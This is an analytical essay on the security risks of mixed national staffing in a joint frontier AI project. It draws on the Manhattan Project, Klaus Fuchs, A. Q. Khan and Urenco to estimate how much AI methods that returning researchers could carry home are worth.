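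France was not a party to the Quebec Agreement, so its citizens in Montreal were working for a partnership that did not include their government. In July 1944 three of them, including the chemists Jules Guéron and Bertrand Goldschmidt, secretly told Charles de Gaulle about the bomb during his visit to Ottawa. They considered his government their own and informed it despite threats and secrecy rules. Hans von Halban, who had led the Montreal laboratory, met his former chief in Paris later that year. Groves suspected a leak and kept Halban in North America for a year. The US Army's official history, from the Office of the Chief of Military History (1985), treats the return of the French scientists as a new strain on the partnership.

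The French went home knowing about reactors and plutonium, but not about weapon design. Lew Kowarski, who had led the building of Canada's first reactor, helped build France's first, which started up in December 1948. Goldschmidt became one of the founders of the French bomb program. France committed to nuclear weapons only in 1954 and opened two research centers for them in 1955. In 1957 the weapons project employed more than 750 people, not counting those producing plutonium, and that number tripled in two years. France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

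French designers thus took about five years without anyone from Los Alamos, roughly as long as the British took with a whole team from there. France did begin those five years with a decade of reactor work behind it, more public information, and proof from the British test that a country did not need to be a superpower to build a bomb. Even so, the comparison suggests that the Mission's experience saved Britain less time than one might expect from its members' senior posts.

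### What joining added

Britain gave up little by sending its scientists abroad, because on its own it would almost certainly not have built a bomb during the war. In early 1943, while the Americans were refusing to cooperate, British officials studied an independent program and concluded that it could not affect the outcome of the war in Europe. Britain spent only about half a million pounds on the work that year, when the Americans already expected their project to cost more than a billion dollars.

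Without what the Mission learned, Britain could still have started a program after the war. It had the MAUD research and plenty of good physicists, and the American government had published a general account of the Manhattan Project in 1945. It also had reactor experience from the Montreal laboratory. Britain had helped start the laboratory before the Quebec Agreement, although work there went slowly until the agreement improved relations with the Americans. Britain would mainly have lacked a tested design. The MAUD Committee had concentrated on uranium and knew nothing of the early American work on plutonium, so a purely British team might also have spent time on the plutonium gun.

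How much time the Mission's knowledge saved Britain depends on which part of the program would have finished last without it. Britain began planning plutonium production in September 1945 and had usable plutonium by 1952. The design team started in mid-1947, and its explosive trials did not show until the summer of 1952 that flaws in the lenses were small enough to accept. The two parts were therefore ready at about the same time. If the Mission's knowledge saved the designers two years, Britain would have tested its bomb in 1954 without it. But if the government had known that its designers were starting from scratch, it might have set them to work in 1945, while engineers were still planning the reactors, and lost no time.

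A reasonable guess is that joining the Manhattan Project brought the British test forward by one or two years. The figure could be higher, since Los Alamos took 27 months with a much larger staff than Britain could gather, but the French experience suggests a lower one. Fakley, who was a senior scientific adviser at the British defense ministry, writes that nobody disputes the considerable benefit to Britain, but does not estimate its size. Some of the benefit was probably confidence, because a minister deciding in 1947 whether to spend scarce money on a bomb could hear from people who had helped build one and, in Penney's case, seen it used.

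### What Britain got back

The knowledge British scientists brought home helped end Britain's complete dependence on the United States for atomic weapons by 1952, but it did not restore Britain's right to be consulted before the Americans used theirs. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee visited Washington in December 1950, President Truman told him that American forces in Korea had no permission to use atomic bombs. But Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, kept Truman from promising to obtain British consent in the future.

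A working program made Britain a more attractive partner. In 1949 the US Department of Defense maintained that Britain would need to "fabricate a considerable number of atomic weapons" to be an equal in any collaboration. Britain's 1952 atomic test was not enough, partly because the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb a month later. Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb in November 1957, and the two countries agreed to resume sharing in 1958. Fakley reports that when their scientists compared notes, they found that their work over the previous 11 years was remarkably similar. The Soviet Union's launch of its first Sputnik satellites in late 1957 also contributed to the agreement, because it made American leaders suddenly feel vulnerable.

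Britain waited six years after the McMahon Act for its own bomb and 12 years for renewed cooperation. It could safely wait because the United States remained an ally and did not use its monopoly to dictate terms, as Cherwell had feared a country with a monopoly might. Partners in an AI project might have much less time to catch up, but they might also need less. Much of Britain's wait was for plutonium, whereas MacAskill's proposal would leave the partners with half of the project's computing power after a breakout.

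## What Klaus Fuchs and A. Q. Khan took from joint projects

Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy in the British Mission at Los Alamos, and A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who took Urenco's centrifuge technology, are probably the two most damaging spies to have worked inside a joint project. Only Fuchs held a post that existed because a partner government had the right to send people, although opponents of mixed staffing can cite both men. Khan got his job because a private contractor hired him and nobody enforced the rule that should have kept him out.

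### Fuchs's route to Los Alamos and Harwell

Fuchs was a German physicist who fled the Nazis to Britain in 1933 and later became a British citizen. According to the History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2020), he had clearance to work on Britain's atomic project from 1941. As soon as he understood what the work was for, he contacted a Soviet agent on his own initiative. He was already a spy when the British Mission went to America about two years later, but the joint project gave him far more information to pass on.

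*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff report of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the American program, traces Fuchs's career. During 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, the uranium enrichment method that the United States came to use almost exclusively after the war. He was one of three British scientists with complete access to that research at Columbia University. He had seen what he needed before the British diffusion team left, and in August he moved to Los Alamos, where he helped design the first bombs and heard about plans for better ones and early ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

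Fuchs returned to Britain in mid-1946 and soon led theoretical physics at Harwell, the main British atomic laboratory. By then he had given Soviet couriers written material, much of it numerical, on gaseous diffusion and on the weapons work at Los Alamos. He later added information about Harwell.

American codebreakers eventually found traces of Fuchs in intercepted Soviet messages, and American officials passed the lead to Britain. MI5, the British security service, interviewed him several times, and he confessed. The police arrested him in February 1950, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

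### How much time the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. It copied the American plutonium design, so nobody doubts that spies helped, but how much time they saved Soviet scientists is an open question.

The table compares estimates from Gordon Dean, Georgy Flerov, the congressional staff and later historians. Dean sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American program after the war. Flerov was a Soviet physicist who had urged Stalin in 1942 to start a bomb program, after noticing that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission.

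| Who made the estimate | Time saved | What the estimate rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, 1950 | One to two years | What the Americans knew of Fuchs's work, with little view of the Soviet program |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | At least 18 months, from four spies together | How far the same information would have advanced the American project |
| Georgy Flerov | One or two years at most | Work inside the Soviet program |
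| Later historians | Six months to two years | Soviet documents and memoirs, most of which appeared after the late 1980s |

American officials in 1950 had reason to overestimate how much spies had helped the Soviets. The United States had just lost its nuclear monopoly much sooner than many of them expected, and spying was a more comfortable explanation than Soviet ability. Flerov and his colleagues had reason to underestimate that help, since a large estimate would have belittled their own work. The figures overlap despite these opposite incentives, which is somewhat reassuring.

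Besides Fuchs, the congressional figure covers David Greenglass, an American machinist at Los Alamos, and two physicists from the Montreal laboratory, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo. Nunn May, who was British, handed a Soviet officer samples of uranium and a written report. Pontecorvo was an Italian who became a British citizen in 1948 and disappeared into the Soviet Union in September 1950. The committee's staff had no proof that he had betrayed anything before he fled. The Soviet Union had tested its bomb a year earlier, so he may have contributed nothing to it.

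The staff arrived at 18 months by imagining that the United States had known early in the war what Soviet intelligence had collected by the end of 1945. Part of the time saved came from avoiding mistakes. The Americans had built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different method, because they could not tell which would work best. Fuchs had worked on the method that proved best, and a Soviet planner who knew this could skip the other two.

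But the comparison holds only if Soviet scientists could use the information as quickly as Americans would have, and David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives reasons to doubt that. The Soviet Union was desperately short of uranium at first, which documents from Los Alamos could not supply, and the reactor that made plutonium for its first bomb started up only in 1948. Igor Kurchatov, who led the program, also had to consider that the intelligence might be wrong or planted, so he had colleagues repeat measurements and calculations. Most of them did not know that American figures existed.

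The second Soviet test, in 1951, gives a rough upper limit of about two years on the time the spies saved. That bomb was a Soviet design, lighter and more powerful than the copy tested in 1949. The estimate assumes that Soviet scientists could have had it ready by the same date without copying anything. They might have finished sooner if it had been their only design, or later if building the copy had taught them things they needed.

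One to two years is therefore a reasonable estimate of the time Soviet espionage saved, and Britain seems to have gained about as much by bringing home its whole team. That is surprising, because the British had people with practical experience and the Soviet Union had mainly papers. But Fuchs's papers contained exact figures, whereas the returning British worked largely from memory, and the Soviet government put far more people and money into using what it had. A leaked document can evidently help a large, determined program as much as a returning team helps a small one.

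### Who checked Fuchs

Only the British investigated Fuchs. The Quebec Agreement contained no procedure for clearing staff, so the agencies that ran the work had to devise one. Britain gave the Manhattan Project written assurances that Fuchs, Nunn May and Pontecorvo were loyal. The Americans did not ask what evidence supported these assurances or how the British had gathered it, because they thought they should accept the word of a sovereign nation.

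British officials had known since 1941 that the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, listed Fuchs as a communist. They could not check this, and a Gestapo accusation was a poor reason to turn away a refugee from Hitler. An American security officer might have reached the same conclusion. But if Groves had seen this evidence, he could at least have asked whether a man with a possible communist past needed access to so much.

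Wartime conditions made this worse. The Soviet Union was an ally, and much of the security effort went into keeping out German, Italian and Japanese agents. About 200,000 people worked on the three countries' atomic projects, and the Army had to hire most of them quickly. Only a few hundred knew enough to give the Soviet Union a broad picture, but because even the project's existence was secret, security officers had to watch everyone instead of concentrating on those few.

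The Americans would not necessarily have caught Fuchs if they had checked him themselves. The Army sent Greenglass to Los Alamos after missing that he had joined the Young Communist League in New York at 16. Greenglass was an American who had grown up in Manhattan, and Fuchs's background was probably harder to check because he was a German whose school friends and former teachers lived in enemy territory.

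A second check helps most when it draws on different evidence. Suppose each country's investigators catch half of all spies. If their successes are independent, two checks together miss only a quarter. In Fuchs's case, both countries' investigators would have lacked the same German records, so a second check would have helped less. Britain would probably have helped more by sending its file along with its assurance.

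Watching Fuchs at work would not have helped much either. He followed security rules scrupulously, avoided talking about politics and was careful about what he said in front of people without clearance. His colleagues were astonished to learn that he was a spy. He spied out of political conviction, not for money, so an investigator looking for debts or a suspiciously expensive car would have found nothing. He did accept small sums, which Soviet officers pressed on their agents partly so that they could blackmail them later.

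### The American spies at Los Alamos

Theodore Hall, a physicist from New York who was 18 when he arrived at the laboratory, also spied for the Soviet Union. He gave Soviet agents information about the implosion bomb in late 1944, before Fuchs had supplied his full description. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, and the public learned what he had done only in the 1990s. The congressional staff's list of four known spies omitted Hall and included only one American, Greenglass, which made the problem look more British than it was.

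Even with Hall included, the comparison is awkward for supporters of mixed staffing. One of the 19 British scientists at Los Alamos was a spy, or about 5 percent. At least two of the laboratory's roughly 3,000 technical staff were American spies, or less than 0.1 percent. Taken at face value, these figures mean a British scientist was almost 80 times as likely to be spying. A single case cannot support such a precise ratio, since one spy among 19 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 26 percent. But Nunn May also entered the joint project through the British side, and possibly Pontecorvo should count too, so chance alone is not a very convincing explanation.

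Britain's reliance on refugees may explain part of the difference. Fuchs and Pontecorvo had both suffered under fascism, and the congressional staff thought this had distorted their political judgment. But Nunn May was born in Britain. He, Greenglass and Fuchs shared a belief in communism, which had followers in every partner country. A rule against foreigners would have kept out Fuchs, but also Frisch, Peierls and other loyal refugees, and it would not have stopped Greenglass or Hall.

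How much the Soviet Union would have lost without Fuchs depends partly on how well its American spies could have replaced him. One of them, Greenglass, made molds for the explosive lenses and drew sketches of the bomb, but he had no scientific training and could not supply a formula concerning the lenses when a Soviet official asked for it. After the courier Harry Gold collected papers from both men on one trip, his superior told him to go back to Fuchs and not to bother with Greenglass. Soviet agents later suggested that Greenglass study science to become more useful.

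Hall understood physics and could have told the Soviet Union that implosion was the right approach, but he was a very junior scientist. Fuchs could explain why the design worked and give the numbers, because the British had such good access to weapons design. Losing Fuchs would probably have been serious for the Soviet Union, but it could still have got information from Los Alamos.

But the joint project also gained the work of everyone else in the British and Canadian teams. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported that American scientists were almost unanimous in thinking the bomb could not have been ready in time without them. Groves disagreed, and the scientists had some reason to be generous to their friends. If the scientists were right, an all-American project would have excluded Fuchs but would not have finished the bomb before the war ended.

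Britain's vetting failures set back its atomic cooperation with its allies. Nunn May belonged to the Canadian spy ring whose discovery had strengthened the case for the McMahon Act. When the police arrested Fuchs, the United States, Britain and Canada suspended new talks on atomic cooperation. The History of Government blog notes that the existence of American spies softened accusations against Britain, and that the wider alliance survived. But one bad appointment can threaten a member's place in a partnership, which gives governments a good reason to vet their people carefully and also a reason to keep quiet if they have failed to do so.

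### How Khan got past Urenco's rule on outsiders

Urenco's founders had foreseen the danger of admitting outsiders, so citizens of a fourth country could see confidential information only if the three governments' Joint Committee expressly agreed. Norman Lamont, a junior British energy minister, explained this rule to the House of Commons in December 1979 and said that nobody had asked for such permission in Khan's case (Hansard, 1979).

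Khan had studied in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium, and had married a Dutch woman. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an engineering consultancy in Amsterdam that worked for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco. Khan therefore worked for a partner's contractor, two steps removed from the governments that had written the rule.

*Peddling Peril*, Albright's history of nuclear smuggling, uses a classified Dutch report to reconstruct how FDO avoided the Joint Committee. FDO said Khan would do only metallurgical research, and estimated that he would see nothing secret enough to require the committee's approval. His supporters told UCN that he had lived in Europe for 11 years and wanted to settle there permanently. The Dutch security service found nothing suspicious. An official at the economics ministry then cleared him for low-level Dutch information, but not for any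 British or German information. The later Dutch inquiry judged that the ministry would very probably have refused him if FDO had described the job properly.

In practice these limits barely restricted Khan. He visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting work. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he had no clearance for the site but went there many times with his employers' consent. He was friendly and helpful, and brought colleagues presents from Pakistan. He also became a valued expert on materials for the whole Dutch centrifuge project, and colleagues got used to showing him things.

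FDO also needed translators, and Khan read German and Dutch. In 1974 he worked in a restricted building at Almelo that staff called the "brain box", where he could read German centrifuge designs. He spent 16 days translating details of a German machine, according to *The Khan Affair (1972-1979)*, a summary of a British government file. He also took classified documents home for his wife to translate into English. FDO had accepted his offer of her help, although she had no clearance.

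The British file contains two explanations of how this happened. In one, Khan had only a "restricted" clearance, the lowest level, and FDO gave him secret work because of a misunderstanding. In the other, he held a secret clearance, and the authorities later forced a security officer to retire for failing to tell the Joint Committee. In both, Britain and West Germany lost the chance to object.

Vetting Khan in 1972 might not have revealed a spy, since he may not have been one yet. By his own account, he decided to act after India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and wrote to Pakistan's prime minister that September. Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited him earlier, but the Dutch inquiry thought it unlikely that Pakistan had planted him from the start. If the inquiry was right, vetting him again after the Indian test would have been a more useful safeguard, because any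 Pakistani engineer with access to enrichment technology then had a new reason to help his country.

### What the Dutch inquiry found he could reach

A group of Dutch officials investigated the Khan affair in 1979 and wrote a secret report, which a radio program obtained many years later. According to VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005), the group concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge FDO had.

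That may have included the 4M, then the most modern Dutch centrifuge. The officials wrote only that Khan could have seen its drawings. VPRO argued that their own appendices left no doubt, because a list of his assignments included metallurgical research for the 4M and translating reports on how to manufacture it. Albright also lists detailed designs of two older Dutch machines and a German one. Khan told a colleague that he knew all the project's secrets and could build a centrifuge.

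The Dutch government gave its parliament a much milder version in 1980. In it, as quoted in Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, officials said they could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or given it to a foreign state. They did find it plausible that Pakistan had acquired sensitive knowledge through him and had saved "considerable" time in setting up a pilot enrichment plant, but they did not mention the 4M. The ministries published the original, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), only after parliament asked for it 25 years later.

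"Considerable" is much vaguer than the estimates for Fuchs, but the saving was probably large. Pakistan did not have the industry to make centrifuge parts, so designs alone would have been of limited use. Khan knew which European companies made the parts for Urenco, and had visited several of them. He later wrote that the project would have collapsed early if Pakistan had tried to build up that industry itself. He was boasting, but the explanation is believable. Pakistan began with a copy of a Dutch centrifuge, which was easier to build than the German one, and bought components from Urenco's suppliers.

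Besides papers, Khan took more than three years' experience of centrifuge work with him when he left the Netherlands in December 1975, and he then ran Pakistan's enrichment program himself. In that respect he was closer to the British scientists who came home from Los Alamos than to Fuchs, who sent information to people he never worked with. Khan could tell Pakistani engineers what equipment to buy and had some idea of what to do when it did not work.

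After Khan took the knowledge to Pakistan, he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Planners of a joint project who consider only the first recipient of a leak may therefore underestimate the harm, since that recipient can pass the technology on to others whom no member would have chosen.

### Four years without a warning

By the fall of 1975 the Dutch had several reasons to suspect Khan. The Pakistani embassy in Brussels had ordered equipment from a French company, which recognized that the specifications came from a UCN report. UCN traced the order to Khan. At a nuclear trade fair in Basel, UCN staff overheard him asking their suppliers odd questions. UCN alerted the economics ministry, and FDO moved him to a less sensitive job.

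Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister, decided not to have Khan arrested. He told Albright that he had not been thinking about the spread of nuclear weapons and was mainly worried that Khan might sell secrets to American or Japanese competitors. Albright suspects that Lubbers also worried about how the British, the Germans and an increasingly antinuclear Dutch public would react. The security service followed Khan for a while but found no clear evidence, perhaps because he had taken his new job as a warning to be careful. Khan then left for Pakistan and did not return to work.

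Lubbers later gave another explanation in Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, saying that the CIA had wanted the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him and learn more. Members of the Dutch parliament debated the claim in 2006, according to the record of its lower house, the Tweede Kamer. They noted that the justice minister had found no sign of American influence in the records, but also that the criminal file on Khan had vanished. If Lubbers was right, the Dutch shared their suspicions with the United States, which did not belong to Urenco, while their two partners knew nothing.

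Khan's colleague Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, had noticed too. He said that in mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. According to a later investigation published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications service, he also reported repeated offers of free tickets to Pakistan. One member of parliament said in the 2006 debate that Veerman had often warned FDO's managers and that they did not listen. Supporters of mixed staffing want well-placed employees like Veerman in a joint project. But he was Dutch and reported to a Dutch contractor, which had broken the rules to hire Khan and had little reason to want the matter to go further.

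Other warnings about the contractors also came to nothing. Henk Slebos, a Dutch friend of Khan's from university, worked for another UCN supplier until it dismissed him for excessive curiosity. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper and Mian, 2007) recounts that his former boss later saw him with a suitcase of centrifuge drawings and told UCN's security staff, who seemed unimpressed. Slebos went on to supply Khan's program for decades. He was a citizen of a member state, so Urenco's rule on outsiders could not have applied to him.

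Britain began asking questions only in April 1979, after newspapers had reported the story. The Dutch government gave the Joint Committee an interim account in June and sent London the full report in October. Tam Dalyell, an opposition member of parliament, demanded to know why people in the Netherlands had kept the breach from their partners for "four long years". Lamont told the House, according to Hansard, that the treaty required members to report an apparent breach, and that the Dutch had reported this one long after it occurred. He had received no satisfactory explanation.

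Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher raised the affair with her Dutch counterpart in December. She said in a written answer the following month that the Dutch report examined how well officials had understood what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980). This suggests a more innocent explanation, that the people who knew the facts did not realise their significance. By March the Dutch government had expressed deep regret and promised to do its utmost to prevent it happening again (Hansard, 1980).

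The delay may have helped Pakistan buy inverters, the electrical equipment that keeps centrifuges spinning at the right speed. A Pakistani official had asked the company Emerson about such equipment in August 1975, and Emerson was suspicious enough to alert its Dutch contacts. Dalyell said that a firm in Wales had since allegedly bought inverters from Emerson's English factory and sent them to Pakistan. Britain did not restrict exports of this type of inverter until November 1978, and Lamont pointed out that selling general-purpose equipment without a license had been legal. A Dutch warning in late 1975 could have given Britain three more years to stop such sales, but British officials might not have used the time, since few people then thought Pakistan could build a centrifuge plant.

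### Shared secrets and national enforcement

Fuchs worked for a member government and Khan for a contractor, but both exploited the fact that the partners pooled their secrets while each country remained responsible for its own checks. After the Americans opened Los Alamos to the British, they relied on a clearance that Britain had given Fuchs in 1941. The safety of German centrifuge designs in the Netherlands depended on whether an Amsterdam company described Khan's job honestly. Neither the Americans nor the Germans had a routine way to find out that their partner's checks had failed.

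After the Khan affair, Urenco's governments decided that their rules were adequate in principle but had been poorly applied. They agreed that each country's security authorities would send regular reports to the Joint Committee. This was an improvement, but each country, including the Netherlands, still reported on itself. A joint AI project could go further and let members inspect each other's vetting, including that of contractors. Governments that want to watch a host for signs of a breakout might nevertheless find it intrusive to be inspected themselves.

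Mixed staffing might even have helped against Khan. A German security officer with the right to question who was reading German designs would have had no loyalty to FDO and could have alerted the West German government. An ordinary German engineer would have been less useful, because staff at Almelo treated Khan as a fully accredited colleague. The engineer would have needed to know what Khan's clearance allowed to see that anything was wrong.

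Both men's secrets went to states outside the partnership, so the two cases are weak evidence about the leaks that mixed staffing makes most likely, in which members' own citizens take knowledge home. Britain also learned from Fuchs, but through his ordinary work at Harwell. The Soviet Union and Pakistan needed a spy because no agreement gave them any access. A project that admits more countries will leave fewer states in that position, but the other members must trust each new member's security checks.

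## What staff could carry home from a frontier AI project

The British scientists who left Los Alamos carried home knowledge that kept its value for years. The bomb Britain tested in 1952 still owed much to an American design from 1945, and Britain had spent much of the intervening time making plutonium. A researcher returning from a joint AI project would likewise know how to build something that takes enormous resources. But AI methods improve so quickly that a year-old secret may be worth little, and rivals already learn or rediscover many such secrets without an insider.

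### Why methods are hard to lock up

A project can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but not its methods, because staff need them to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that a laboratory's methods are held in code on developers' own drives, in documents and collaboration tools, and in the memories of researchers, executives and many other staff. The same training recipe may exist in all these places, so even perfect protection of the code would not stop a thief from stealing a document or getting a developer to talk.

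Some methods are too large for anyone to memorize, such as a complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. But the most valuable methods are not always the largest. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 said the idea behind the transformer, the design that modern language models use, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

RAND asked 20 experts to judge how feasible various methods of theft would be for attackers of different strengths. They worried most about leaks through people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or social event. They thought even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees. RAND defines such an attacker as roughly one person with some professional expertise, a few days and at most $1,000. These ratings are opinions rather than a count of actual leaks. Still, a member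 state would be much better placed than that attacker, since it would know the returning engineer's name and might be paying their salary.

How much returning staff could add to a national program depends partly on what outsiders can work out for themselves. When a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, its rivals can see that the approach works and try to reproduce it. But a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign in the finished model, so returning staff would be most useful for what they know about such tricks.

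RAND's main proposed defense is to divide knowledge among small groups, but AI tools could undermine it. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might accidentally show a Dutch engineer a method from a team whose work the engineer isn't allowed to see, even if the engineer wasn't looking for it.

A method can also improve every model its new owner later builds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers it toward the ones they prefer. An adversary that had learned this technique before its inventors published it could have made each of its own later models much more useful, even without obtaining a finished model.

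### What a one-year head start is worth

According to RAND's report, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language model performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is roughly a threefold improvement each year, close to Aschenbrenner's estimate. RAND did not try to estimate the damage from any particular leak, but its figure can be used for a rough calculation.

Suppose a Dutch national program's methods are a year behind the joint project's, and it needs 30,000 chips running for 100 days to train a model. If a researcher comes home knowing all of the project's methods, the program can train the same model with 10,000 chips in the same 100 days, or with all 30,000 in about 33 days.

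How long the saving lasts depends on what the program does next. The table's second column assumes that the program would have improved threefold over the following year anyway. The third assumes that it uses the researcher's knowledge without improving on it, and the fourth assumes that it improves on that knowledge threefold a year.

| Months after the return | Chips needed without the researcher | With the researcher's knowledge, unimproved | With the researcher's knowledge, improved at full speed |
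|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 22,800 | 10,000 | 7,600 |
| 6 | 17,300 | 10,000 | 5,800 |
| 9 | 13,200 | 10,000 | 4,400 |
| 12 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,300 |

If the program adds nothing to the knowledge, the saving falls from 67 percent to 42 percent after six months and disappears after a year. If the program improves on it at full speed, the saving stays at two-thirds. The actual saving is probably somewhere in between, because a small national program would struggle to match the pace of a much larger project, but its researchers would surely learn something from what they had been told.

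In the unimproved case, if a waiting period kept the researcher out of the national program for six months, the program would save 42 percent at the start instead of 67. With a one-year wait, the program would save nothing. For nuclear weapons, by contrast, a one-year wait would have achieved little, because Fat Man was still worth copying years after the war.

But one person is unlikely to know everything. If the year's threefold gain came from ten equally useful methods and the researcher knows three, the program still needs about 21,600 chips, only 28 percent fewer than without them. Ten researchers from ten different teams could bring home the full set, much as Penney's colleagues pooled what they remembered.

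Regular staff rotation would help a national program more than any single researcher's return. If one fully informed researcher came home every six months, the program's methods would never be more than six months behind the joint project's. The program would need at most about 1.7 times as much computing as the joint project to get the same result, compared with three times if it stayed a year behind. It could keep up almost indefinitely without discovering much itself, as long as its government kept staff inside the project.

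The threefold rate is an average. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others could remain valuable for years. Their data end in 2023. If methods were now improving tenfold a year, the same head start would save 90 percent at first, but under the assumptions of the third column it would still be gone in twelve months.

Leading developers are ahead in computing as well as methods. According to RAND's report, the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Combined with the threefold gain from methods, this leaves a program with last year's methods and computing about fifteen times behind in effective computing. Returning staff could cut that gap to fivefold, and the program would need more hardware to close the rest.

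### What a researcher cannot carry

China shows how hard it is to obtain the machines. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, compared Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, with the world's largest. They estimated how much power the Huawei site's computers could use from satellite images of its cooling equipment. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside.

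The result was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Together they have the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

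The table compares these sites with some wider estimates. Epoch AI derived the OpenAI figure from OpenAI's statement of its data centers' electric power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both chips in China and machines abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet.

| Site, company or country | Computing capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 |
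| The same site in early 2028, projected | 141,000 |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million |
| All of OpenAI's data centers | About 1.7 million |
| All of China | About 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) |

A site like this also takes money, electricity and time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the cost so far at $6.4 billion and the computers' power use at 170 megawatts. EFAI's budget of more than €1 billion would cover roughly a fifth of that cost. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, the first building was running by June 2025, and the site reached its present capacity in August 2026. The size of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, Horinger would fall from 7 percent of the size of the largest site to about 3 percent by early 2028, even after its planned expansion.

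Part of China's problem is that it cannot freely buy the best chips. Epoch AI estimated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, its output in 2028 would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Knowing how to train a model does not relieve that shortage. American allies can generally buy Nvidia's chips, so money, electricity and time would limit them more than export controls do.

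For now, most member states have little computing power of their own. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than a single site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

This could change by the early 2030s. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects totaling 4 gigawatts in South Korea and 3.6 gigawatts in Canada, two of the founding members in MacAskill's proposal, and predicts 21 gigawatts for Europe by 2031. If Canada completed all its projects and got only as much computing per megawatt as Huawei does at Horinger, it would have about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, as much as the estimate for OpenAI. Better chips would give it more. Some of these projects may never be finished, and a government would still have to get access from their owners. But if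 a member had that much computing, the main thing it lacked might be methods.

MacAskill's proposal could bring that moment forward, because half of the joint project's computing power would be in the other founders' countries. The shortage of chips would then be less of an obstacle to their returning engineers building a rival.

Training data are also too bulky to memorize. A researcher can remember how to select and clean the text, but somebody at home still has to assemble it. A researcher who had worked on one stage of training would also need colleagues who understood the others. The need for practical skills, which slowed Britain's bomb designers, probably matters here too.

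DeepSeek, the usual example of clever methods making up for a lack of money, spent around $1.6 billion on servers in total, according to an analysis cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The $5.6 million that the company reported for its V3 model covered only computing for the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. A national program that inherited DeepSeek's methods could skip some of the experiments, but it would still need a lot of servers to carry on from there.

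Even so, comparing single sites exaggerates the obstacle. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they take about 2.4 years to make up for having a fourteenth of the computing. A Chinese laboratory limited to Horinger should therefore be more than two years behind the Americans, but the best Chinese models are only months behind. Chinese developers can use many sites, some of them abroad, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI. A national program needs to match only the computing that a leading developer spends on its best model, not all of America's.

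A shortage of computing may limit a national program more in running a model than in training it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that comparing the quality of models overlooks the advantage of having more computing, which could let the United States run ten times as many AI workers. Suppose the host broke out and a partner then used leaked methods to train an equally good model. If the host had ten times the computing, it could still run ten copies for every one of the partner's, so the partner would be much less able to counter the host than the equal quality of their models suggests.

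### How fast AI abilities spread already

Returning staff can save a national program only the time it would otherwise need to catch up. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give some idea of how long that is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each major open-weight model's score.

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship models had similar gaps at release, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

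Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months on a measure of hacking and other computer security skills. The gap may therefore be widest in some of the abilities that governments would most want to contain.

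If methods were also only three months apart, a leak would be worth fairly little, because three months of progress at the threefold rate cuts the computing needed by about 24 percent, compared with 67 percent for a full year. But a small gap in scores does not prove an equally small gap in methods. Two laboratories can reach the same score with different methods, and one may have used far more computing.

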